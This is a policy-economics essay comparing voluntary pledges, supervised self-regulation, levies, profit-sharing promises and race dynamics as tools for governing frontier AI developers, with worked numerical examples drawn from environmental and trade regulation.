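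Bova and colleagues find that regulators stop investing in tests if they are paid only for the offenders they catch. A good regulator deters unsafe work, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. They recommend paying a regulator unless it misses unsafe work that it should have found. Any industry body funded by fines on its members would face the same problem.

### Is a pledge with penalties still voluntary?

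In Han and colleagues' scheme, developers choose whether to sign, and the only consequence of refusing is their rivals' recklessness. Developers that sign and then break their promise are penalized. Han and colleagues place the scheme closer to law than to soft law, meaning codes and standards that nobody can enforce in court. They expect an international institution to enforce it, because developers can be anywhere. No such institution exists for AI, so the penalties are harder to arrange than the model implies.

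*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that choose to meet a higher standard of care. In return, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. If a developer expected such lawsuits to cost $200 million a year and certification to cost $50 million, it would join. It would remain free to leave, but losing the certificate would cost it a net $150 million a year.

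A developer will value the protection only as much as it fears being sued. Thomas argues that AI companies will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they couldn't pay for one. Ball's incentive is therefore likely to be weakest for the largest accidents. It could still work well for fraud or cyberattacks, where claims are frequent and a solvent company would have to pay them.

### Self-regulation under a supervisor

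The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US financial markets, has relied on supervised self-regulation since 1934. Every US brokerage firm has to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body with a budget of $1.3 billion. FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud and customer protection, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The SEC approves the rules and requires a majority of independent directors on FINRA's board. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to federal court.

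Thomas proposes the same arrangement for AI. Congress would create a supervising agency and require companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join a single body. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body, since every major developer except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. In Thomas's example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the body could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law.

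Compulsory membership removes the temptation to leave that undermined partial pacts in the automation model. It also means the commitment is no longer voluntary, since companies choose the wording of the rules but must obey them. Because companies can't opt out where the risk is low, the rules have to match the level of risk closely. FINRA can adjust its rules fairly quickly. Minor changes take effect on publication, with 60 days for the SEC to reverse them, and major ones often take a few months.

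The main objection is that the companies would write rules that suit themselves. Thomas accepts that this is a danger but thinks it is smaller in AI than among brokers. A supervisor can watch a dozen developers more closely than FINRA's 3,000 members, and rules can do little to keep out small competitors when a leading model already costs billions of dollars. But Thomas acknowledges that having so few developers also adds to the danger, because each would have far more political influence than a typical broker.

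Finance also shows the risk of letting rivals write rules together. In 1994, academics noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, a self-regulated market, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on governing boards. An AI body that could delay everyone's releases would need at least as much outside scrutiny, because delays can raise prices as well as improve safety.

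Under a supervised body, a developer that passed every required test would pay nothing for the remaining risk, whereas a levy would charge it for each unit of activity. But the body could block a dangerous release outright, while a rich developer might pay the levy and go ahead.

### The threat of a law or a levy

Companies also volunteer restraint to avoid legislation that would be worse for them. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli developed the standard theory in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the 1997 paper's model, a regulator offers a polluter an agreement, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may act. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off. How much pollution it prevents depends on the probability of legislation. A high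 enough probability can produce the best level of pollution reduction for society, but doesn't guarantee it.

To see why the type of law matters, suppose a company emits 20 units of pollution, each of which does $10 of harm. Cutting emissions by *a* units costs the company *a*²/2 dollars, so cutting one more unit costs about *a* dollars. The efficient cut is 10 units, where that cost equals the $10 of harm prevented.

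If the threatened law is a standard that requires the company to cut emissions by 10 units, complying would cost it $50. A voluntary cut of 10 units costs the same, so the company agrees to it only if the law is certain to pass. If the threatened law is a levy of $10 a unit, the company would cut 10 units at a cost of $50 and pay $100 on the 10 units it still emits. Because the levy would cost it $150 in total, the company will volunteer the efficient cut of 10 units once the chance of the levy reaches one in three.

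| Chance that the law passes | Largest cut the company would volunteer to avoid a standard | Largest cut it would volunteer to avoid a levy | Smallest cut worth accepting for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 33% | 5.8 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 17.3 | 10.0 |

The last column assumes that the regulator compares the avoided harm, minus the company's costs, with what it could expect from the law. If a levy has a one-in-three chance of passing, any cut between 1.8 and 10 units leaves both sides at least as well off as waiting for the law. The cut they agree on depends on who bargains better. If the levy were certain to pass, it could push the company to cut 17 units, which is more than the efficient amount.

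The levy is the stronger threat because the company would also pay $100 to the treasury. If the government promised to return that money to the company as a lump sum, the threat would shrink to $50, the same as the standard. The company also has three times as much reason to fight the levy, so the levy may be less likely to pass. In this example, the levy remains the stronger threat as long as it is more than a third as likely to pass as the standard.

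### What lobbying does to the threat

In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's (2000) model, citizens have to pay to organise a campaign for a law, and companies can volunteer enough of a cut in pollution that the campaign is no longer worth its cost. Suppose citizens in the worked example could win the standard by spending $40. They would avoid $100 of harm, for a net gain of $60. If the company first volunteers a cut of 6 units, at a cost of $18, citizens get the same $60 benefit without campaigning. A campaign would then prevent only another $40 of harm, which is what it would cost. The company saves $32 compared with meeting the standard. It pollutes more than the law would have allowed, but nobody is worse off than if the campaign had gone ahead.

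The argument so far assumes that companies keep the agreements they sign. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops that assumption because few real agreements have legal force. If a company breaks its agreement, the regulator can only ask the legislature for a law, which would come later. The company therefore complies only if this costs less than the discounted cost of the law, including the campaign contributions it would make to weaken that law. Otherwise it may sign only to gain time, without intending to comply.

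In Glachant's model, lobbying weakens the law a company would face if it broke its agreement, but it also costs money, which the company saves by keeping the agreement. Suppose legislators in the worked example give public welfare a weight of 0.8 and contributions 0.2. They would pass a standard of 8 units, and the company would spend $32 on cutting emissions and $8 on contributions. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would keep an agreement to cut up to 8.5 units, slightly more than the law would require. With a discount factor of 0.5, the limit would be 6.3 units.

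If lobbying is much more effective, so that public welfare has a weight of only 0.4, the law would require a cut of 4 units, while a patient company would keep an agreement to cut 6. In this example, the agreement achieves a larger cut than the law whenever the discount factor is greater than the weight on public welfare. In the published version of the paper, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), Glachant similarly concludes that such agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the company nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. The agreement never reaches the efficient cut of 10, and it does better than the law mainly because lobbying would make the law so weak.

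### When the threat hangs over a whole industry

A government usually threatens an industry rather than a single company, which lets some companies leave the work to others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical companies that each emit 10 units and earn $100. The government wants total emissions of 16 units and will impose a $4 levy if the companies miss the target. Under the levy, each would cut to 8 units and be left with $64.

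If both companies join a voluntary scheme, each cuts to 8 units and earns $96. If only one joins, it can still meet the target by cutting to 6 units. It then earns $84, which is better than $64, while the outsider earns $100. Neither has a reason to change its choice, so one company makes all the cuts. They cost $16 in total instead of $8, because the last units are the most expensive to remove.

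A tougher target can keep the scheme from starting. If the government wants total emissions of 12, a company that joins alone has to cut to 2 units and earns $36, the same as under the levy, so neither company gains by being the only one to join.

In a version for larger industries, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) shows that full membership is never stable. Companies leave until the remaining members are no better off than under the levy. With the same profits and a target of 8 units per company, members would cut by 6 units each, so a third of the companies would make all the cuts, whether the industry had nine companies or nine hundred. The cuts would cost three times as much as under the levy, but the industry would still gain overall by avoiding the levy, so Dawson and Segerson expect it to lobby for the voluntary scheme.

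They point out one advantage for the government, which only has to measure total emissions and doesn't have to collect anything. Regulators can measure the air or water around a group of factories, but they have no equivalent for the total risk from AI models. They would have to inspect each developer, which removes much of that advantage.

Their result that free-riding doesn't depend on the number of companies also requires members to know that the scheme will fail if they leave. This is more plausible for four leading developers than for nine hundred companies. In a race, though, a developer that does the others' share of the safety work would lose ground to them as well as money, so it would take a larger threat to keep it in the scheme.

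### When a weak pledge keeps a stronger law away

Research on pollution supports the idea that threats account for much of the effect of voluntary commitments. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises a study in which voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation cut them significantly. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think that voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong threat.

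A pledge can weaken the threat that makes companies keep it. In the worked example, a one-in-three chance of a levy makes the company willing to cut 10 units. If legislators turn to other matters after the signing and the chance falls to one in ten, the company's best choice is to cut no more than 5.5 units, whatever it promised. If it had bargained well, it would have promised only 1.8 units to start with, which is a fair exchange for the regulator only if the regulator judged the chance of a law correctly and the company keeps its word.

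Whether such a pledge does harm depends on what the government would otherwise have done. In the model in Lyon (2000), *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, governments may use voluntary programmes as weak substitutes for environmental taxes that political opposition rules out. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that such agreements are popular with the companies they affect and can help where other measures face strong opposition. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, find that how pre-emptive self-regulation affects welfare depends on which policy instruments the regulator has.

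If a levy had no chance of passing, a weak pledge displaces nothing and may do some good. A weak pledge does the most harm when a levy was close to passing and the pledge took away the last few votes it needed. Outsiders can rarely tell which case they are in, and companies have a strong incentive to describe a levy as both unnecessary and impossible to pass.

A legislature can pass the levy first and suspend it for as long as independent inspectors confirm that the industry is meeting its target, so that the levy doesn't become less likely once companies sign. *Participation in and Compliance with Public Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Xepapadeas and Passa, 2004) similarly finds that full participation and compliance require the government to commit in advance to probabilities of legislation and inspection, or to set a suitable standard and fine. But a suspended levy takes as many votes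 to pass as an ordinary one. The White House accord of September 2026 has no such levy behind it.

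## Who keeps the extra profit when output is held back?

Companies have more reason to fight a levy than an equally strict limit on output, because under the limit they keep the scarcity rent.

Suppose many companies sell an AI service that costs $20 a unit to supply, and each unit does $30 of harm to outsiders. Buyers take 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. Without restraint, the companies sell 80 units at $20. The best output for society is 50 units, where the last buyer values the service at $50, equal to the supply cost plus the harm. Whatever policy cuts output to 50 units, the price rises to $50. Supplying a unit still costs $20, so someone gains $30 on each one, or $1,500 in all.

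*A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) compares eight kinds of policy and shows that they can all lead to the same output but divide the gains very differently. It doesn't discuss pledges, but a pledge that every company keeps works like a limit on output. The table applies the comparison to the AI service and gives changes from the unrestrained market, in dollars.

| Policy | Buyers | Companies | Treasury | Outsiders | Total |
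|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge that every company keeps | −1,950 | +1,500 | 0 | +900 | +450 |
| 50 permits, free to existing companies | −1,950 | +1,500 | 0 | +900 | +450 |
| 50 permits, sold at auction | −1,950 | 0 | +1,500 | +900 | +450 |
| Levy of $30 a unit | −1,950 | 0 | +1,500 | +900 | +450 |
| Payment to companies of $30 for each unit cut | −1,950 | +2,400 | −900 | +900 | +450 |
| Limit of 50 units, price frozen at $20 | −450 | 0 | 0 | +900 | +450 |

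Buyers lose $1,500 by paying more for the 50 units they still buy, and $450 by giving up 30 units that were worth more to them than the old price. Competition had already reduced the companies' profit to zero, and the levy leaves it there. They would still oppose the levy because they have to sell equipment at a loss and lay people off during the transition, which Fullerton's comparison leaves out.

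Buyers may not gain from the price freeze, although it looks like their best deal, because they want 80 units and only 50 are on sale. If they queue, each will wait until the lost time is worth as much as the $30 saved. The queue then wastes the whole $1,500 that buyers would have saved, and society ends up $1,050 worse off than with no restraint. A developer that rationed a popular model without raising its price would make users compete for access in a similar way.

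### Why polluters asked for limits

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this difference in 1975 to explain why governments so often regulate pollution directly when most economists recommend a tax. *'Cleaning up' while cleaning up?* (Leidy and Hoekman, 1994) summarises Buchanan and Tullock's argument that companies prefer a limit because it can give them profits like those of a cartel, a group of sellers that agree to hold output down.

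Those profits last only if newcomers can't compete them away, so companies also want strict enforcement and barriers to entry. Leidy and Hoekman note that governments often supply the barriers by holding new factories to much tougher standards than existing ones. Environmental groups like the tough standards, and so do existing companies, because they face fewer rivals.

The companies usually capture slightly less than a tax would raise. A limit that gives every company a smaller quota leaves them all running below their cheapest scale, whereas a tax drives some out of business and lets the rest run at full capacity. If the quotas raised the unit cost in the example from $20 to $23, the companies' extra profit would be $1,350 instead of $1,500.

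There can be reasons beyond self-interest to prefer limits to taxes. *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, Yohe's comment on Buchanan and Tullock's paper, cites research on regulation under uncertainty that weakens the general case for taxes. If a regulator misjudges companies' costs, a tax can leave output far too high, while a limit fixes the quantity. This matters most when harm rises steeply beyond some point.

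### Exporters that agreed to sell less

Trade policy offers a close parallel to the choice between a pledge and a levy. A tariff is a charge on imports. A voluntary export restraint is a promise by foreign companies or their government to export less, usually to avoid a tariff or quota. In 1981, for example, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year.

If a voluntary export limit raises the price of an imported car by $1,000 and exporters still sell 1.5 million cars, buyers pay them an extra $1.5 billion. A tariff that cut imports by the same amount would raise the price just as much, but the importing country's treasury would collect the money. Domestic carmakers gain either way, because they can raise their own prices.

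Leidy and Hoekman argue that limits on pollution can lead to limits on trade. When a government restricts domestic factories, imports fill part of the gap, and the surge helps the industry make a case for protection. Companies that have divided the home market among themselves can then ask foreign sellers to accept a share too. In 1989, 33 of the arrangements restraining exports to the United States, about half, covered steel. American steelmakers had high pollution-control costs, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since they had many other reasons to seek protection.

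Members of the World Trade Organization agreed to ban export restraints in the treaties that took effect in 1995, but they kept a related instrument, the price undertaking. A country that finds foreign companies dumping, meaning selling abroad for less than at home or below cost, can charge an anti-dumping duty. An exporter can avoid the duty by promising to charge a minimum price.

The European Union and China reached such a settlement over solar panels in 2013. The European Commission had announced duties averaging about 47%. It then accepted an undertaking in which Chinese exporters promised a minimum price, widely reported as 56 cents a watt, on up to seven gigawatts of panels a year. Exporters that didn't join had to pay the duties.

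A 47% duty also brings the price to about 56 cents for an exporter that would otherwise have charged 38 cents. European buyers would pay the same either way, but under the undertaking the exporter keeps the 18 cents a watt that would go to the public budget under the duty. On seven gigawatts, that comes to about €1.3 billion a year. The exporters still had a motive to cheat, for instance by secretly refunding part of the price to win customers. In 2015 the Commission expelled several companies from the undertaking for breaking its terms.

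### When a few companies already hold output back

A market with few sellers needs less restraint, because each already sells less to keep the price up. In the next table, *N* companies sell the same AI service, with the same $20 cost and $30 of harm per unit. They compete as in the earlier Cournot market and together sell 80*N*/(*N* + 1) units. The efficient output is still 50 units, which gives welfare of $1,250.

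| Companies | Units sold without restraint | Welfare | Industry profit | Levy per unit that brings output to 50 | Levy revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $1,200 | $1,600 | −$20 | −$1,000 |
| 2 | 53.3 | $1,244 | $1,422 | $5 | $250 |
| 3 | 60 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $13.33 | $667 |
| 5 | 66.7 | $1,111 | $889 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Many | 80 | $800 | $0 | $30 | $1,500 |

A levy of *t* acts like a higher unit cost, so it cuts total sales to (80 − *t*)*N*/(*N* + 1). Setting this equal to 50 gives a levy of 30 − 50/*N*. The $30 is the harm per unit, and 50/*N* is subtracted because companies already hold output back. A single seller holds back so much that the formula gives a subsidy of $20 a unit, or $1,000 in total. Few governments would pay a monopolist to do more of something harmful, even if the calculation supported it.

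Buchanan argued in 1969 that a tax equal to the full harm suits only competitive industries, and in 1980 A. H. Barnett worked out the lower rate that suits a monopoly. Charging the full $30 in the example would cut a single seller's output to 25 units and welfare to about $938. The full rate would also lower welfare with two or three sellers, but with five it would raise welfare from $1,111 to $1,215.

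Companies that can choose their pact's level of restraint act as a single seller would. Together they sell 40 units at $60, earn $1,600 and produce welfare of $1,200, however many join. The pact lowers welfare from $1,244 when there are two companies, leaves it unchanged when there are three, and raises it from $1,111 when there are five. With many companies, it raises welfare by half, from $800, because so much harm was uncorrected without it.

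These results depend on the size of the harm. If each unit did $20 of harm or less, the pact would never help, because the efficient output would be 60 units or more. If each unit did $40 of harm, the efficient output would be exactly the 40 units produced under the pact. The answer also changes if sellers compete on price. Two sellers in such a Bertrand market would end up in the table's bottom row, so a pact between them would help.

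The government could instead ask the industry to pledge the efficient output of 50 units. Two companies would earn a combined $1,500, up from $1,422 without restraint, and five would also earn $1,500, up from $889. Under a levy that reaches the same output, two companies would keep $1,250 in total and five would keep $500. An industry of two or more companies would therefore, as a whole, welcome the pledge and resist the levy.

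### How much should market power lower the levy?

Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, tested Buchanan's argument on the US cement industry, whose plants emit a lot of carbon dioxide and sell in regional markets with few competitors. They used 25 years of data to build a model in which companies open, close and expand plants, then simulated several ways of charging for emissions.

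In the simulation by Fowlie and colleagues, a carbon charge of $21 a ton, equal to the harm as the US government then valued it, reduced welfare by more than $1 billion. Companies closed plants or let them shrink, which gave the remaining companies more market power, and imports from places without a charge replaced some of the lost output. Welfare barely fell in a simpler version that held each plant's capacity fixed. If each ton did $21 of harm, the best charge was zero in every scheme they considered, but at $55 of harm it was above zero, though still below the full harm.

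Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann argued in 1984 that the gains from a pollution tax would probably be much larger than the losses from weaker competition. The cement study found otherwise, but only for one industry with expensive plants and foreign competitors. Its result also depends on the value given to the harm, so it is weak evidence about a levy aimed at much larger damage.

Entry can remove the case for a discount on the levy. Suppose companies in the example keep entering until their profits only just cover a fixed set-up cost. Each entrant takes most of its customers from existing companies but adds its whole set-up cost to society's total costs, so too many companies enter. A levy deters some of them. With the example's straight-line demand, and ignoring that companies come in whole numbers, this benefit exactly offsets the loss from lower output, so the best levy is again the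 full $30.

*Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* finds that the best tax can exceed the harm when entry is free. It also finds that a licence fee combined with a tax below the harm can do better than a tax alone, because the fee limits entry directly. A government planning a lower rate for a concentrated AI industry would therefore need to know whether the industry's profits were about to attract more developers.

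Another way to protect output is to charge companies only for harm above an allowance that grows with their sales. Ino and Matsumura (2020) show that a tax at the full rate then produces the best outcome for society, even with few sellers. In the example with five companies, an allowance of a third of the harm on each unit would cut the charge per unit from $30 to $20, the right levy for that market. A company would still save $30 for every $30 of harm it avoided.

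### How a rebate changes companies' preferences

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, companies automate too much because each bears only part of the lost sales. Whether they would accept a levy depends on how much revenue it raises for the treasury. The table uses the model's illustrative values for seven companies and shows profit as the gain per worker compared with no automation.

| Arrangement | Share automated | Profit (wage = 1) | Profit (wage = $100) |
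|---|---|---|---|
| Pact that everyone keeps | 35% | 0.061 | $6.13 |
| No restraint | 65% | 0.016 | $1.63 |
| Levy, revenue kept by the treasury | 35% | −0.044 | −$4.38 |
| Levy, revenue returned to companies | 35% | 0.061 | $6.13 |

Companies pay the levy of $30 a task on 35% of their tasks, which costs them $10.50 per worker, more than the $4.50 they gain from restraining one another. Under these values, a levy without a rebate leaves companies worse off than no restraint whenever there is more than one company. A company could therefore accept the case against over-automation and still lobby for a pledge instead of a levy.

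The rebate has to be a lump sum that doesn't depend on what a company pays. If each company got its own money back, the levy would change nothing. Even an equal split among seven companies would return a seventh of each extra dollar to the company that paid it, so the rate would have to rise from $30 to $35 to have the same effect.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers, since a rebate rewards the companies that automate and gives nothing to the people they laid off. Like other support that replaces lost wages, payments to workers would also shrink the problem. Their formulas imply that if each displaced worker received the levy paid on the lost job, the right levy would be $21. Companies would automate 45.5% of tasks and earn $0.80 per worker, which is less than they would earn without restraint but much better than losing $4.38. Each displaced worker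 would lose $49 instead of $70.

Such payments could also give workers less reason to look for a new job or retrain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore suggest short-term payments alongside training. Training is slower, but if it worked, later levies would be smaller.

A rebate can also make a levy better than equal limits for people who cause harm to each other. Main and Baird (1976) corrected Buchanan and Tullock's analysis of this case in another comment on their paper, *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*. Suppose Ann and Bob each buy 10 units of something that bothers them both, at $10 a unit. A tax of $4 a unit leads Ann to cut back to 4 units and Bob, who finds it harder, to 8. Together they pay $48 in tax, and each gets $24 back. Counting the rebate and the units given up, Ann is $4 worse off and Bob $12, before any benefit from the reduced nuisance. A limit of 6 units each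 achieves the same total but costs Ann $5.33 and Bob $16, so both prefer the tax.

Ann switches to the limit if she values each dollar of government revenue at less than about 94 cents, and Bob switches below about 83 cents. Main and Baird think such doubts about government revenue explain why people ask for equal limits. For AI developers, an equal pledge costs more in total than a levy with a rebate, because some developers can cut back at lower cost than others, but a developer will choose the levy only if it trusts the government to return the money.

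### When a safety pledge is also a cartel

A pact to sell 40 units has the same effect on buyers whether its members want to protect the public or raise the price, and competition law focuses on that effect. Fullerton observes that governments normally forbid companies to agree on lower output, yet an environmental rule can require them to reduce output and let them keep the profits.

American courts have been skeptical of the argument that safety justifies such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't allow companies to decide that competition itself is harmful. By the same reasoning, AI developers would have trouble defending a joint promise to release fewer or weaker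 models by arguing that competition makes them careless.

In Europe, companies can defend an agreement by showing that its benefits outweigh its cost to consumers, but this can be difficult. In 2013, Dutch energy companies planned to close five old coal power stations together as part of a national energy agreement. The Dutch competition authority counted cleaner air as a benefit but concluded that it didn't justify the higher electricity prices.

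Suppose five companies in the AI example form a pact. Buyers lose $1,422, outsiders gain $800 and the companies gain $711. The net gain is $89, but an authority that compares only buyers' losses with outsiders' gains would block the pact. If it also counted the companies' profit, it would allow the pact, but other companies could then more easily present price-fixing as a public service.

A government could reduce the conflict by choosing the level of restraint itself. If it set output at 50 units instead of 40, buyers would lose $972 compared with five unrestrained companies, while outsiders would gain $500 and the companies $611. The net gain would rise to $139. If the government also auctioned the right to sell those units, it would collect up to $1,500, but the arrangement would then effectively be a levy.

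A pact's high price also attracts newcomers. If the members hold their sales at 40 units, a company outside the pact earns the most by selling 20. Total sales rise to 60, the price falls from $60 to $40, and the members' profit halves to $800 while the newcomer earns $400. Members therefore have a strong motive to ask for safety rules that newcomers can't afford to meet. A costly rule might still be justified, but the members' support for it isn't evidence of that.

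### Promising to share the profit

Under some proposals, developers would keep the profit at first and share it later. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI developers sign a legally binding commitment to donate part of any profits far larger than any company has earned before. The share would rise with profit, as with income tax brackets.

The best time to ask for such a promise is before anyone knows who will earn the money. Suppose a developer promises half of any annual profit above $1 trillion and thinks it has a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion a year. The promise would cost it $500 billion a year if that happened, but only $5 billion a year on average. In return, it might win the trust of employees and governments. But once the profit arrived, the developer could save $500 billion a year by getting out of the promise, for example by moving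 the business to a company that never signed.

Sharing profit also limits harm much less than a levy does. As with the capital income tax in the automation model, a company that keeps a fixed percentage of its profit still earns the most at the same output. For the $20 AI service, the next table compares the money raised by a 20% share of all profits, by a windfall promise of half of each company's profit above $500, and by the levy that brings output to 50 units.

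| Companies | 20% of all profit | Half of each company's profit above $500 | Efficient levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $320 | $550 | −$1,000 |
| 2 | $284 | $211 | $250 |
| 3 | $240 | $0 | $667 |
| 5 | $178 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Many | $0 | $0 | $1,500 |

Profit-sharing raises the most money when a single company dominates, while a levy raises the most in a crowded market. A windfall promise is even more sensitive to the number of companies, because each rival's share of a huge total profit can fall below the threshold. Developers that expect fierce competition can therefore sign generous windfall clauses without expecting to pay much. The table assumes that output doesn't change when companies share their profit, but a promise that applied to future products could reduce investment in them.

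Equity gives the public a share of profit without waiting for a threshold. In 2026 OpenAI offered equity to a public fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory alternative. A fund with a 20% stake would receive a fifth of any dividends and could sell its shares. Neither version would change the company's most profitable level of output, so neither would replace a levy on harm.

A company that gives shares to a public fund voluntarily chooses how many to give, when to give them and what voting rights the fund gets, whereas legislators set these terms in a compulsory transfer. A company that sees a one-in-four chance of having to hand over 20% of its shares would be willing to offer up to 5% to remove that risk. Legislators who expected to pass the compulsory version would give up three quarters of its value by accepting, even though the law currently requires nothing. But after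 a compulsory transfer, investors who expect the government to take another stake later will put less money into new projects.

Either version gives the government a financial interest in high profits. If the five companies in the example formed a pact, a public fund with 20% of their shares would gain $142 a year while buyers lost $1,422. The government would also have to decide whether to allow the pact. An independent fund without voting rights would reduce this conflict of interest, but its income would still depend on the companies' profits.

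The money may also arrive too late for workers who lose their jobs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models a single AI developer that raises its price and slows the spread of AI, so workers' wages fall less than they would under competition. But when AI first starts to replace people, the developer's profit grows more slowly than the cost of compensating them, so the government also has to tax engineers and other workers whose pay AI has raised. The profit becomes large enough to cover the cost alone only later. A windfall promise with a high threshold would start paying even later than that.

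Buyers in other countries would also help to pay for the fund. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as the United Kingdom that uses foreign-owned AI. The owner's rent, set at about an eighth of national output, leaves the country as licence fees, much as the extra profit from an export restraint does. If the owner's pricing power grows as AI spreads, the rent could double to a quarter of output. These are assumptions about a possible future. The country could tax the developer's revenue there, or the fees as they leave, whereas a tax on residents' wealth can't reach the fees and taxes on local company profits mostly miss them. British customers would gain nothing if an American developer gave shares to an American fund, although their payments would have added to the value of those shares.

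## What changes when developers race to be first?

A developer that finishes first may win customers, staff and investors that its rivals then lose. The prize is the same size whoever wins it, so developers as a group gain nothing from competing for it, but each has a reason to hurry. This adds to the incentive in the automation model, where each company bears only part of the harm it does to the industry.

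### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of this race, which later work builds on. *N* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

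A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all choose the same safety level *s*, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* times *e* more than losing. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/*N* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *µ*/(*eN*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

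The next table uses the paper's formulas to show the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

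Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology and joint projects. But their model does not include calendar time, so it cannot be used to estimate the value of a month's delay or the size of the levy needed to cause one.

### What is a month of delay worth?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race over time. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a fixed share of its computing power into research that makes its AI more capable, 5% into safety research, and the rest into serving customers.

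Compute doubles every six months in this model, and quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. A developer that uses a smaller share of its compute for research therefore doesn't finish takeoff much later, because it has more compute by the later stages. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at a research share of 50% and 22.1 months at 25%.

The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, if none has happened yet. It comes partly from keeping a dangerous model in use and partly from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A catastrophe wipes out every developer's business, whoever caused it.

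The hazards over the takeoff period add up to a total, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the reduction in *H* from one more month of delay. Developers that take longer know more about safety at each stage, but also spend more time with dangerous models in use. At a 50% research share, the extra knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.11 a month and the extra exposure raises it by less than 0.03. That leaves a *V* of 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. If every developer took one more month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

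### The hurdle for accepting a delay

Suppose each of three developers has a business worth $100 billion whoever leads the market, and the leader also wins a prize worth $300 billion. These amounts are invented, but they make the prize half of the industry's total value of $600 billion, which is the share Gan assumes and calls *π*. If the developers are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so each has a stake of $200 billion, made up of its business and a third of the prize.

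Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by about 1.08. The contest sensitivity, *κ* (kappa), measures this effect, and Gan sets it at 0.075 a month. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level.

Suppose a common rule delays all three developers by a month. Their odds don't change, but their money arrives a month later. At a monthly discount rate, *r*, of 0.25%, the delay costs each developer $0.5 billion. Together they gain from the delay if *V* is at least *r*.

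If a lottery decides who gets the prize, a developer that slows down alone still loses 0.25% of its stake. But its systems carry only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay reduces *H* by only *V*/3. It accepts the delay only if *V* is at least 3*r*, or *Nr* with *N* developers.

In a race, a developer that delays by one month also lowers its chance of winning by *κ*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*), or about 1.7 percentage points. On a $300 billion prize, that is an expected loss of $5 billion, or 2.5% of its stake. In general, the loss is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of the stake. Adding the loss from discounting and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle in the last row.

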